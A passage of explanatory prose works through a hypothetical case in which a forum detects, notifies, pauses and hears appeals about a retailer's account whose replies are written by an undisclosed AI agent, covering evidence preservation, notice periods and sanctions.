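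The forum saves the replies and the account's records before contacting anyone, since the operator could edit or delete posts once notified. If the agent signs its requests, the forum also saves the public key, which the operator could later remove from the web. Suppose the records show 616 replies in 28 days, or 22 a day, with no gap longer than three hours. One person could hardly keep that up, but three employees working in shifts could. The forum therefore has good reason to ask whether an agent runs the account, but not enough evidence to impose a penalty.

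The platform sends the notice to the registered email address as well as to the account's inbox, where the agent might be the only reader. The notice quotes the rule and describes the pattern of activity. The retailer has seven days to comply or to show that people write the replies. This is longer than the three days Vitest allows, because a small shop may be slow to check its email and a week of biased advice about grinders does little harm.

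Nobody replies, so on the eighth day the forum pauses the account. The account can no longer post or vote, but its old answers stay online and its holder can still log in and respond. Neither of GitHub's main sanctions both keeps old content online and lets the holder log in. If the agent had been threatening a member or posting hundreds of messages an hour, the forum should have paused the account first and sent the notice afterwards.

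On the tenth day, the retailer notices that the account has stopped posting and finds the email. The retailer admits that an AI agent writes the replies and adds a line to the profile naming the shop. The forum lifts the pause and tells the member what happened.

If the retailer falsely claimed that an employee had written everything, and couldn't explain why the login records showed that all the replies came from a rented server, the forum could instead suspend the account and ban the retailer from running agents. If nobody answered within 30 days, the forum could suspend the account but couldn't ban an operator it had never identified.

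The retailer can appeal against a suspension or a ban. The forum tells the retailer which rule it broke, what the records show and which accounts the decision covers. An agent may draft the appeal, but a named person has to confirm the facts. A moderator who wasn't involved in the first decision reviews the appeal. If three employees did share the account, a work schedule and a short call would probably be enough to settle the matter. The forum would then restore the account and remove the suspicion from its record, so that it doesn't affect how the next report is handled.
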